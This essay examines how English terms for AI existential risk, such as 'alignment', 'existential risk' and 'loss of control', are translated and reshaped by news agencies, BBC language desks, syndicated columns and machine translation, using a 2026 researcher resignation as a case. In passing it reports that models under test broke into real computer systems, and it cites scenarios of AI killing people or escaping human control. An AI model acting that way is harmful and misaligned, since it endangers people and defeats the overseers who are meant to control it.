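# How the English vocabulary of AI existential risk enters other countries' news

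## The words, where they came from and what it means for them to spread

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists, most of them in the United States and Britain, developed the idea in English. From about 2000 they built a vocabulary around it: "existential risk", "alignment", "AI safety" and "loss of control", and later "frontier AI" and the mocking "doomer". For most of that time, few people outside the field used these words. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, politicians and reporters began to use them.

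Most of the world's readers do not get their news in English. They meet the vocabulary of AI existential risk through news agencies (organisations such as AFP, Reuters and AP, which sell reports to other outlets), through translated books and opinion pieces, and through laws and summit declarations in their own languages. Somebody along the way decides whether to keep the English word, how to explain it and which expert to call, and readers see only the result.

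### The English terms

"Existential risk" is the easiest of the terms to trace. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal "existential". These would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He evidently regarded the term as his own. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, his announcement of the paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'".

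The second half of Bostrom's definition, which is easy to overlook, covers disasters that leave people alive but permanently block humanity's development. A conventional world war doesn't qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it. AI was only one of the risks he listed, along with nuclear war, engineered viruses and self-replicating nanomachines. His example of a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

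"Alignment" names the effort to prevent mistakes of that kind. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want, but he had no term for the problem. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, titled a research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of a "value alignment problem". Researchers later shortened the phrase to "alignment", which now means both the goal and the research field that pursues it.

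Definitions of alignment differ on what an AI system should be aligned with. *What is AI Alignment?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), sets the standard as "what people actually want". Engineers often mean something narrower, a system that pursues what its designers or users intend. A model that runs its owner's fraud scheme would fit this definition but not Stanford's. The word is not self-explanatory to English speakers either. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2026, Hall explained it as the problem of matching a model's behaviour and apparent objectives to human wishes.

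"AI safety" is a wider and vaguer term. It covers the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, and people disagree about which harms count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made the phrase respectable among machine-learning researchers. The paper was about accidents and hardly dealt with extinction. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it could clean faster that way. Amodei now heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, where "safety" covers everything from such accidents to human extinction.

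"Frontier AI" came from policy papers. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, applied "frontier" to highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. That same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and for its November summit at Bletchley Park it defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. This definition, now the usual one, leaves out danger and compares a model only with its contemporaries, so a system can be frontier AI one year and not the next without changing.

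"Loss of control" is an everyday phrase, used of drivers and their cars, for example. In the AI debate it means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, asked in an open letter whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization". That October the British government used the phrase as a heading in a discussion paper on frontier AI, alongside headings for misuse and harms to society. Because the words are so ordinary, a reader or translator can easily miss that they are a technical term.

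In the 2000s, "doomer" meant somewho expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial civilisation, and around 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a gloomy young man in a black hat. Its use for people who expect AI to cause catastrophe became common in 2023. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, *The Economist* divided the industry into "doomers" and "boomers". Opponents use the label more than the people it describes do, often as an insult.

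### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the passage the next morning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also judged the risk from current models to be low, which Agence France-Presse (AFP) included in its French report, Noovo Info's *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026)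 in Quebec. Over the summer, models under test at both companies had broken into real computer systems. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report, MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On 9 September the Spanish agency EFE's account ran in Spain as Público's *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026) and in Paraguay as ABC Color's *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic porque su compañía y OpenAI juegan* (2026). In India, Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* covered the story in English, and the English page of Euronews' *'A gamble with our lives'* (2026) linked to the same story in twelve other languages. A week after the resignation Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing for the Center for AI Safety, which works to raise public attention to AI risk, reported in *Anthropic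 Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that this attention had surged.

### Loanword, calque, paraphrase

A writer can keep a foreign term, translate its parts or explain the idea in other words. A loanword is a foreign word that speakers keep as it is or respell, like French *week-end*. A calque translates the parts of a foreign expression into native words, as French *gratte-ciel* (literally "scrape-sky") does with English "skyscraper". A paraphrase gives the meaning in ordinary words without naming the term. AFP's report on Coxon contains all three.

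Coxon had said that his colleagues spoke of "crunchtime" and "endgame". AFP kept both English words in quotation marks and glossed them in French as *moment décisif* (decisive moment) and *fin de partie* (end of the game). A linguist might hesitate to call them loanwords until French writers use them without quotation marks or a gloss. The Moroccan outlet La Nouvelle Tribune, whose site is in French, went further and reported the resignation on 10 September under a headline entirely in English, *I Quit Anthropic. AI Could Literally Kill Us* (El Khyat, 2026).

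AFP rendered "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, as *auto-amélioration récursive*, a calque, or part-for-part translation. AFP explained this term too, describing a stage beyond which a model would design its own successor outside all human control. Without the explanation, a French reader could understand each word and still have little idea what the phrase refers to.

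The paraphrase is the most revealing of the three. Hubinger had written that Anthropic had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence". AFP reported that it had no plan yet to make sure that an AI surpassing human abilities *obéisse encore à ses concepteurs* (still obeys its designers). It also described Hubinger as a safety manager, although his job title contains the word "alignment", so the term never appears in the article. General readers probably understood the paraphrase better than they would have understood the technical term, but because they never saw the term, they cannot look it up or recognise it in the next article. The paraphrase also changed the meaning, because obedience is not quite alignment. Stanford HAI's definition expressly rules out systems that follow instructions literally in harmful ways, as Bostrom's machine followed the mathematician's.

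A writer can combine the methods. A government or terminology body can later adopt one of the resulting terms as an official equivalent, which other writers then copy.

### Domestication

Researchers who study international news call it "domestication" when journalists tie a foreign event to the people, institutions and concerns of their own country. Michael Gurevitch, Mark Levy and Itzhak Roeh described the process in *The Global Newsroom* (1991), a study of television stations that drew on the same exchange of foreign footage. They found that editors in different countries could build different stories from the same pictures, because a distant event has to fit a narrative that the local audience already knows. A newspaper domesticates a story about an American AI company when it asks a professor at the national university for an opinion, or works out how the government's own AI bill would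 apply.

Translation scholars use "domestication" in a different sense. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti used it for a style of translation that reads as if the author had written in the target language. Its opposite, foreignization, leaves the reader aware that the text came from elsewhere.

An article can be domesticated by one of these standards and not by the other. AFP's treatment of Hubinger's sentence is domesticated in Venuti's sense, since nothing in the French shows that it translates an English technical term. By the standard of news research, the report is hardly domesticated. Its companies and legislators are American, and the remedy it discusses would come from Washington. The page on which Noovo Info ran the report does have one local item, a notice, apparently added by the outlet, about an event at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where experts would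 discuss AI safety. But the event was about young people's mental health, a different danger from the one in the article. Domestication in the news researchers' sense is what matters for whether a country makes the idea its own.

### Word, concept and belief

When people say that the vocabulary of AI risk has spread to a country, they may mean that its newspapers print the words, that its readers understand the ideas, or that its readers think the danger is real. Any of these can happen without the others.

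The term "existential risk", the concept behind it and belief in the danger can spread separately, as an invented Portuguese-language daily, the *Correio do Vale*, illustrates. After Coxon's resignation, it prints an editorial that correctly explains *risco existencial* as human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but dismisses the claim of such a risk as advertising by companies about to sell shares. A week later, its sports page uses the term without Bostrom's concept, calling a tax bill a *risco existencial* for the local football club. A retired teacher who has never come across the term writes to the letters page that computers will kill us all one day. A researcher who searched the newspaper's archive for *risco existencial* would miss her letter, the only one of the three pieces to express belief in the danger, and count the editorial and the sports story as hits.

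Coverage in September 2026 often conveyed the idea of existential risk without using the term. Público ran a headline that AI could *matarnos a todos* (kill us all) by the end of the decade, and in Uruguay, Zeballos Báez (2026) used the headline *Podría causar la extinción humana* (It could cause human extinction). Readers need no definition of either phrase. But these headlines convey only the extinction half of Bostrom's concept, which also includes cases where people survive but permanently lose the future they could have had.

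Bostrom counts a danger as a risk as long as people have grounds to give it some probability, even if it later proves impossible. He called the first atomic bomb test an existential risk because some of those involved feared it might ignite the atmosphere. On that view, someone can agree that AI poses an existential risk and still think the chance is tiny. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, set Hubinger's figure beside a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The comparison with Hubinger is loose because his estimate has a ten-year limit and the survey questions had none. The second survey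 figure should not be higher than the first, since extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction. Either the wording changed the answers or different people answered. If wording can affect specialists reading English, a translator's choice of words might also affect newspaper readers, though the survey does not show this.

Some people know both the word and the concept well but don't commit to the belief. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the summer's break-ins were generally security incidents that better security practice could address. He readily admitted that alignment looks much harder to work on than his own field, and he declined to make any predictions.

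## How news agencies and multilingual newsrooms carry the words

In AFP's French report on Coxon, somebody at the agency chose to write about obedience instead of using the word "alignment". Agency reports often carry only the agency's name, so readers cannot tell who made the choice. News agencies have translated for as long as they have existed. Charles-Louis Havas, whose Paris firm was the forerunner of AFP, started out in the 1830s by translating foreign newspapers for the French press. AFP now publishes in six languages and has 2,400 staff of 100 nationalities, according to the company description that the Canadian site Digital Journal prints under an AFP story. The BBC, which runs newsrooms in dozens of languages, also supplies articles to newspapers abroad, much as an agency does.

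### From the English original to the local headline

Coxon and Hubinger wrote their posts for people who already knew what "recursive self-improvement" meant, so English-language reporters were the first to decide how much of this language to keep and how much to explain. On a breaking story, reporters have minutes to decide. Liv McMahon, a BBC technology reporter, had most of a week for an explainer on the fears about AI, since Coxon resigned on 8 September and translations of McMahon's article appeared from the 14th. Translators mostly work from the article, not the posts behind it, so a term the reporter leaves out will probably stay out.

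The agency's language desk, a team of journalists who produce the service in a language such as Spanish or Portuguese, then decides which of the day's stories to offer. The team also translates them, and can shorten the text, move paragraphs and add background. A big story arrives first as a one-line alert, then as a paragraph or two, then in a series of longer versions, so the desk has to settle on a translation for an unfamiliar term while the reporter is still writing. For an explainer, the desk has hours, sometimes a day, to choose one.

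Newspapers that subscribe to an agency can usually cut its text or combine it with other material. *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026), published by the Turkish English-language newspaper Daily Sabah, carries the byline "Daily Sabah with Agencies", so readers can't tell which agency supplied which sentence. Other subscribers change very little. An earlier AFP explainer ran in Bangladesh's Prothom Alo and on Digital Journal under the same headline, *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, and with the same passage about Stephen Hawking. Neither outlet had to translate it, because both publish in English.

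Last, a web editor at the newspaper can write a new headline and standfirst, the summary line beneath it. The editor also picks the photograph and links. This may take a few minutes, and nobody does it when the newspaper publishes a feed automatically. Yet the headline is the part most people see, and it can affect how they understand the rest. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people articles with accurate or slightly misleading headlines. The misleading headlines affected what readers remembered and inferred, even though the articles contained the correct information.

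Some reports use a local idiom instead of translating an English term. On 19 September the Spanish agency EFE published an explainer from Madrid built around four scientists, which ran in Paraguay as ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"* (2026). The headline uses an everyday Spanish idiom for something slipping out of our hands, which means much the same as "loss of control" but doesn't read as a foreign term. According to EFE, a close variant of the phrase had been the mantra of the preceding days.

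### Journalists who translate

In 1989 the Danish linguist Karen Stetting proposed the word "transediting" for the grey area between translating and editing. She had noticed that people who translate for a practical purpose constantly tidy clumsy sentences, fit the material to a new use and adjust it to what readers in another culture know. A Brazilian journalist who translates an article and adds that OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT is transediting.

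In *Translation in Global News* (2009), the best-known book on news translation, Esperança Bielsa and Susan Bassnett found that news agencies give translation to journalists rather than trained translators, and that these journalists regard it as part of writing news. They are loyal to the event and the new reader, and much less to the wording of the source. According to Bielsa and Bassnett, the changes they most often make are replacing the headline and opening, removing details the new readers don't need, adding background, reordering paragraphs and summarising.

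Lucile Davier studied the Swiss operations of AFP and the Swiss national agency, ATS. Switzerland has four national languages, and agency journalists there move between languages every day. *The paradoxical invisibility of translation in the highly multilingual context of news agencies* (2014) reports that the journalists nonetheless hardly thought of their work as translation, and that the agencies gave translation little recognition as a skill. Readers are even less aware of it, since the finished report rarely carries a translator's name.

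Christina Schäffner, another translation scholar, objected in *Rethinking Transediting* (2012) that Stetting's term makes ordinary translation sound like word-for-word copying, when translators have always adapted texts to their readers. The dispute is mostly about a label, but the merging of translation and editing makes it harder to trace a term through the news. When "alignment" is missing from a French report, the journalist may have found the word too obscure or cut the sentence for length, and the published text looks the same either way.

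None of these studies dealt with the vocabulary of AI risk, and apparently no published study follows such terms through an agency desk. The research shows who makes the choices and how much freedom they have, but not whether "alignment" fares any worse than a term from another field, such as central banking.

### A BBC explainer in Brazil

McMahon's explainer is a good test case because two BBC desks translated it. BBC News Brasil published it in Portuguese as McMahon's *Por que há o temor sobre IA acabar com a humanidade* (2026), and BBC News Mundo, the Spanish-language service, produced a version that ran in Costa Rica as Teletica's *Por qué hay preocupaciones de que la IA pueda amenazar a la humanidad* (2026). The desks probably followed McMahon's English where their versions agree closely, and at least one moved away from it where they differ.

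| | BBC News Brasil | BBC News Mundo |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | fear of AI *acabar com* (putting an end to) humanity | concerns that AI might *amenazar* (threaten) humanity |
| Standfirst | the fear that AI is an *ameaça existencial* (existential threat) is back at the centre of debate | calls for regulation are growing as worried researchers and executives issue warnings |
| Second half of the gloss on alignment | keeping the technology *em sintonia* (in tune) with what people consider important | getting AI to *se alinee* (align) with human values |
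| What OpenAI and Anthropic aim to protect people from | *riscos à sua existência* (risks to their existence) | *sus riesgos existenciales* (its, or their, existential risks) |
| Superintelligence | a technology *ainda teórica* (still theoretical) | a *teórica* (theoretical) technology |

The Brazilian headline is stronger. Both versions refer to a "threat" in their subheadings, which suggests that McMahon did too and that someone in Brazil strengthened it to extinction. The headline isn't false, since the article reports Hubinger's estimate and the headline's second half is a question about whether the risk is real. But people who read only the headline will see extinction in São Paulo and something vaguer in San José.

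Both desks kept the word for alignment (*alinhamento*, *alineación*) and explained it in two sentences. The first, nearly identical in the two languages, describes a field that tries to build human ethical principles into AI. This gloss is presumably McMahon's own, and it gives the broad meaning of alignment rather than the engineers' narrower one. The second sentence is circular in Spanish because it explains *alineación* with the verb *alinearse*, while the Brazilian desk used different words and so explained the idea.

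The Brazilian desk was also clearer about existential risk. In the Spanish sentence, *sus* could refer to either the technology or the people, so a reader new to the expression has to work out whose existence is at stake. The Portuguese sentence avoids this ambiguity, but it omits the technical term. The related phrase *ameaça existencial* appears in the standfirst without explanation, so nothing connects the expression to its meaning for a Brazilian reader.

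Both desks conveyed "loss of control" without difficulty. In both languages, Coxon warns that the people developing the technology are losing control of it, a sentence that can be translated word for word.

Several smaller changes are of kinds on Bielsa and Bassnett's list. The Brazilian desk added that OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude, that the companies are American, and that Alan Turing, who is only named in the Spanish text, was a British scientist who lived from 1912 to 1954. It also appears to have cut a reference to cynicism. According to the Spanish version, some people suggest, "perhaps with some cynicism", that the companies want regulation to entrench their dominance. The Brazilian version makes this suspicion sound more respectable by leaving out the cynicism, attributing the argument to unnamed critics, and explaining that rules could protect today's leaders against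 present and future competitors.

The desks also translated a quotation differently. *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, reprints Hubinger's words as "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The Brazilian desk twice put *matar todos os humanos* (kill all humans) in quotation marks. The Spanish desk first quoted him as saying that AI might *mate* (kill) all humans and then, five paragraphs later, that it *pueda acabar con* (could finish off) all humans. Both are fair translations, but a Spanish reader would conclude that he had said two different things.

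The newspaper Estado de Minas, in Belo Horizonte, republished the Brazilian version on the morning of 15 September, sixteen minutes after Correio Braziliense, a newspaper in Brasília, had put it online. Estado de Minas kept the headline and the standfirst, and the opening paragraphs match those in Correio Braziliense. Neither newspaper changed McMahon's argument, but they framed it differently. Above the headline, Correio Braziliense placed the word *Alerta* (warning) and Estado de Minas the word *Polêmica* (controversy). Estado de Minas also linked the phrase "risks of artificial intelligence" to its own story about a meeting of the UN Security Council, and between two paragraphs it inserted a link to a report that Donald Trump had denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI.

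The byline on McMahon's article on the Estado de Minas site reads "Liv McMahon - Repórter de Tecnologia", next to the BBC News logo. It credits no translator. Many readers probably assume that McMahon wrote the text in Portuguese, including the parts a colleague in Brazil added.

### Two agency reports

Other readers got the same events from agencies. On 11 September, three days before the first Spanish copies of the BBC article, Noovo Info in Quebec published an AFP explainer, *Technologies apocalyptiques* (2026). The full headline is a question about whether AI could kill us all, but the article is calmer. Its main expert is Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who gave alignment its name. He describes ways a future AI might wipe people out, such as spreading new diseases or tricking someone into starting a nuclear war, but says these fears do not concern today's systems. For the next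 year or two, he thinks the highest risk is that humans will misuse AI, for example in a terrorist attack.

In this article too, AFP called Hubinger *responsable de la sécurité* (head of safety, or of security). The American opinion piece *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) kept "alignment" in Hubinger's job title, and the BBC desks named his field and explained it. AFP's article was an explainer with room to define the term, so lack of space does not obviously explain the omission.

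AFP's translation also lost a repeated phrase. Coxon had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and Hubinger echoed him with "we really do earnestly believe". In French, Coxon's colleagues believe it *sincèrement* and Hubinger believes it *vraiment* (really). Each sentence is translated well, but French readers can't tell that Hubinger was repeating Coxon's words to confirm them.

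Noovo Info illustrated the story with a photograph from the rival agency AP. It shows the head of an education company talking to teachers in South Carolina, none of whom have any part in the story. A video about Canadian bank executives and regulators, who had met in April to discuss an Anthropic model, gives the page a local angle. The page also mentions the statement on extinction that hundreds of experts signed in 2023, but the link there leads to Noovo Info's own report on Coxon's resignation instead of the statement.

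AFP's explainer may also be the source of *IA pode aniquilar a humanidade?* (Could AI annihilate humanity?), an article in the Porto Alegre newspaper Correio do Povo. Correio do Povo ran it under its own byline, but the photograph comes from AFP and the summary resembles the agency's opening, including the quotation marks around "superintelligent" and the doubt about governments' ability to regulate. If the text is AFP's, the byline omits both the agency and the translator.

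The Estadão agency, which belongs to the publisher of the São Paulo newspaper O Estado de S. Paulo, covered the warnings in a report that the financial site InfoMoney ran on 14 September. InfoMoney's restrained headline, *Novos alertas sobre IA reacendem debate sobre controle da tecnologia* (2026), means "New warnings about AI rekindle debate about control of the technology". Here *controle da tecnologia* could refer to government regulation or to people's ability to keep a machine in check. Those are separate debates, although the second is a reason for the first.

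The standfirst on InfoMoney begins with "the statement", although nothing before it mentions one, and breaks off mid-clause after *ameaças existenciais que a IA* (existential threats that AI). Software probably cut it out of the report at a fixed length. As a result, readers see the most technical phrase on the page at the top, in large type, without an explanation or a verb. The standfirst also attributes the warnings to "two former safety researchers" at Anthropic. If the second is Hubinger, the agency was wrong to call him "former", because he still worked there.

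The two agencies' reports suggest that a frightening headline and technical vocabulary need not go together. AFP's explainer had a headline about everyone dying but avoided the word "alignment", while the Estadão report had a sober headline and used "existential threats" as if readers knew the phrase.

### One desk, many newspapers

BBC News Mundo's translation was republished more widely than the Brazilian one. Besides Teletica, Prensa Libre (2026) in Guatemala, MDZ Online in Argentina and La Prensa in Panama published it under the same headline. On La Prensa's site, the first words of McMahon's article, her name and job title, ended up in the summary field. Prensa Libre filed its copy under *feed de agencias* (agency feed). Teletica and Prensa Libre both give the publication time as 12:18 p.m. on 14 September, which suggests an automatic feed. Most likely, no editor at either outlet considered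 whether *alineación* was the right word or noticed that its explanation was circular.

A day later the Chilean site El Mostrador published *Por qué preocupa que la IA pueda amenazar a la humanidad* (2026). Its headline is close enough to BBC News Mundo's to suggest the same source, though El Mostrador had at least rewritten the headline and standfirst.

Copying on this scale is normal in the news business. Jelle Boumans and colleagues compared Dutch news with the output of the national agency, ANP, in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (2018), and found that news sites relied on agency text even more than printed newspapers did. Copying helps a new term because readers in several countries meet the same word and can look it up. But it also spreads the desk's mistakes, and a correction has to reach every site that took the text.

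The copies can also lead researchers to overestimate how widely a word is used. If a search of Latin American news for *alineación* returns hits from Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and Argentina, all four may be copies of one article in which a BBC News Mundo journalist chose the word.

A headline from a central desk spreads in the same way, even when it claims more than the reporting supports. On 13 September, BBC News Brasil published a report on an interview with Coxon, with a headline that included *Profissionais de IA estão 'genuinamente assustados' com futuro da humanidade* ("AI professionals are 'genuinely scared' about humanity's future") (Livesay, 2026). According to McMahon's explainer two days later, Coxon told the BBC that he and other Anthropic employees were genuinely scared. The headline extended this claim from employees of one company to AI professionals in general, though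 its full version is less misleading because it attributes the claim to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic.

### Machine translation

Broadcasters and newspapers increasingly use software to draft translations. In July 2021, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, began a news exchange called A European Perspective with ten of them. When a Portuguese editor approves a story for sharing, a broadcaster elsewhere can request it in its own language, and software translates it. Someone at the original broadcaster checks the translation, and the receiving newsroom usually checks it again. The broadcasters said the whole process could take less than an hour. Le Monde also combined software with human revision when it launched an English edition in 2022.

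The EBU still promotes this work. In the notice for its *Radio News Webinar* on making media multilingual, it presented A European Perspective as a networked newsroom and EuroVOX as a set of transcription and translation tools. It called both successful, but they are its own products, and the notice includes no error rates.

A language desk that receives a machine-translated draft in seconds can offer more stories, including long explainers that it would otherwise have skipped. Readers of smaller languages probably benefit most. Euronews's article on Coxon linked to versions in twelve other languages, a scale that is hard to sustain if people translate every sentence from scratch.

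Whether software makes terms more consistent depends on how a newsroom sets it up. If editors give the program a list of approved translations, it can use the same word for "alignment" in every article. Without a list, current systems use the most likely wording for each sentence, so the translation can change from one sentence to the next. People are inconsistent too, so BBC News Mundo's two versions of Hubinger's quotation could have come from a tired journalist, two journalists or a program. A list of terms would not have helped, because "kill all humans" isn't a term, but professional translation software that stores how the translator rendered a phrase earlier in the text might have helped.

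Errors are the harder problem. Dale Bechtel, an editor at the Swiss public service SWI swissinfo.ch, said in 2021 that he worried less about how the program translated individual words than about their usage. For example, ministries with the same function have different names in different countries, and an editor who knows both countries has to correct the names. AI risk terms cause similar trouble. "Alignment", "safety" and "frontier" are ordinary words with ordinary translations, and a program that picks those translations will produce a sentence with no visible error.

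Readers are poor at catching such mistakes. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat tested how people react to bad machine translations. Users quickly lost trust in the system when its sentences were clumsy, but lost much less when the sentences were smooth and had the wrong meaning. Translation programs now write much more smoothly than they did then, so an editor with ten minutes to check an article may have fewer warning signs.

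AFP wrote about obedience where a translation program would probably have translated "alignment" as the nearest French noun. Readers in Quebec would have seen the term in that translation but not known what it meant unless an editor had explained it.

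## Translated opinion pieces, books and open letters

AFP could replace "alignment" with a phrase about obedience because it was writing its own report. A newspaper that runs a translated opinion piece has much less freedom, since the argument belongs to a named author who may read the translation and complain. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in his TIME essay *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) that recent cybersecurity incidents had been "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". A foreign reporter covering the essay could fairly have described it as a warning about hacking, but a translator would have had to find words for "lose control".

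Copyright law also treats the two kinds of text differently. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise translations of their work and lets them object to distortions that would harm their reputation. It doesn't protect the news of the day, so anyone may retell the facts of Coxon's resignation in their own words.

An opinion editor decides whether to run a piece, writes the headline and the introduction under it, and picks the photograph. The rest of the text is the author's, apart from small house-style changes and sometimes cuts. The translator may not get a credit.

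### Project Syndicate

Project Syndicate supplies opinion pieces by politicians, academics and business leaders to more than 500 news outlets in 156 countries. It began in the early 1990s to help newly independent media in post-communist Europe, and it still charges newspapers according to what they can afford. Outlets in rich countries pay for the rights, which allows more than half of the members to get the columns free or at a reduced price. Foundations, including the Open Society Foundations and the Gates Foundation, also contribute.

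Project Syndicate translates the columns from English into 13 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian and Russian, and usually provides the translations free. Member newspapers have translated columns into about 50 more, such as Bengali, Farsi and Swahili. Project Syndicate's sales page, *Bringing the world's most important ideas to your audience*, advertises translations into more than 15 languages, with others on request. In 2023 the organisation distributed 1,451 commentaries, which outlets published 18,621 times, or about 13 times each, far fewer than the membership figure suggests. But as with BBC News Mundo's *alineación*, every newspaper that uses a translation also adopts its translator's choice of words.

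Project Syndicate's *Creating a Syndication System with Impact in Mind* describes how a local newspaper receives a column. The editor gets an email, logs in to a portal and finds the column with its word count, some images and a list of available languages. The editor can copy the text by hand or connect the newspaper's publishing system to the syndicate's, in which case later corrections arrive automatically.

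An editor without money for translation can publish an essay only in the languages offered on its page. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) describes the "gorilla problem", the worry that a more intelligent species might treat humans as humans have treated gorillas. The essay's page offers only English, so readers in Lisbon or Jakarta will see it in their own language only if a local newspaper translates it.

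Project Syndicate distributes both sides of the argument. Its collection *The AI Apocalypse?* contains opposing views, including that of the financier George Soros, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it will be virtually impossible to regulate. (Soros founded the Open Society Foundations, one of the syndicate's backers.) The introduction to another collection, *The Real AI Risks*, calls a science-fiction apocalypse "not impossible" but puts more immediate threats to security and democracy first.

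Project Syndicate's editors seem to favour the word "apocalypse", which is convenient because most European languages already have it. In 2018 they published *Preventing an AI Apocalypse*, a column by Seth Baum, who runs an American think tank on global catastrophes. The French title, *Pour empêcher une apocalypse de l'IA*, is almost a word-for-word translation. The World Economic Forum republished the English text under a longer and milder headline, *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018), with a photograph of a humanoid robot at a switchboard. The introduction to the English column described machines that "take over the world, and kill us all". On its website, the Forum introduced the French version with two sentences from Baum's opening paragraph about AI transforming nearly every sector of society. A French reader who read only the title and those two sentences would not have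 learned that Baum meant "apocalypse" literally.

### One column in English, Italian and Spanish

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a plan to build "humanist superintelligence", an advanced AI that would stay under human control. His long essay on Microsoft's website, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), explained the verbs "contain" and "align" in brackets. The next day Project Syndicate published a much shorter version, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), without those explanations. It said that nobody had reassuring answers about how to "contain or align these systems", but readers and translators had to work out the difference between the two verbs themselves.

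Newspapers that ran the column in English mainly changed the headline or introduction. In India, Mint ran it as Suleyman's *Humanist superintelligence* (2025), with the headline claim that such a machine would "either elude or endow humanity". Mint also lightly edited the text, for example by spelling out "artificial intelligence" in the first sentence. Addis Fortune in Ethiopia gave Suleyman (2025) a new introduction drawn from his second paragraph, and the New Zealand site interest.co.nz turned the headline for Suleyman (2025) into a warning.

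When the Irish magazine Business & Finance ran Suleyman's column in March 2026, it kept the headline but made an error in the summary. The original summary said that people must avoid systems that can "adopt their own purposes", but the magazine printed "adapt". This obscures Suleyman's fear that an AI might adopt a purpose nobody gave it, because adapting a purpose sounds like something a user might ask for.

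The Italian financial newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore published Suleyman's column in Italian, and software then translated it back into English for the newspaper's English site, under the title *The new challenge of artificial humanism*. This retranslated version is indirect evidence of the Italian wording, but some of the changes are easy to explain.

| Suleyman's English | The same passage after Italian and back |
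|---|---|
| "safety" as a top priority | "security" as a top priority |
| keeping humanity "secure" | keeping humanity "safe" |
| "reasoning models" | "reasoning patterns" |
| "contained, value-aligned" | "controlled" and "in line with values" |
| whatever purpose a system might "eventually arrive at" | whatever goal it "might achieve" |

Italian uses *sicurezza* for both safety and security, and *sicuro* for both safe and secure. The software that translated the text back into English chose the wrong word both times, turning "safety" into "security" and "secure" into "safe". *Modelli* can likewise mean models or patterns. An Italian reader would have noticed nothing odd in either case.

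The last two changes matter more. "In line with values" is pleasant and vague, and hardly anyone would recognise it as a technical term, though "align" and "aligned" survived elsewhere in the column. Suleyman worried that a machine might acquire its own purposes, but in the back-translation it merely achieves a goal, as a satnav does. Either the Italian translator or the software could have lost this distinction.

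The newspaper's introduction departed further from Suleyman's views than anything in the text. According to the English version, AI "now exceeds human performance in any task". Suleyman had used that as a definition of superintelligence and placed it in the future, saying only that AI had already overtaken people in some ways. If the Italian introduction made the same claim, the most prominent sentence after the headline was one that Suleyman had not written and would probably have disputed.

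Il Sole 24 Ore did not name the column's translator, but its note about the author credited Francesco Zago with translating Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* into Italian. Book translators generally have a contract and a credit on the title page, while a syndicated column may pass between editors with only the author's name on it.

Spanish-language readers could find the same ideas in a news report about the longer essay. Cuba's communications ministry, MINCOM, reposted the report, which used the calque *superinteligencia humanista*. The reporter split the argument into quotations joined by verbs such as *prosigue* (he goes on) and *defiende* (he maintains). These verbs make it clear that the argument is one man's, which is easy to forget in a signed column, but they also mark places where the reporter could leave sentences out.

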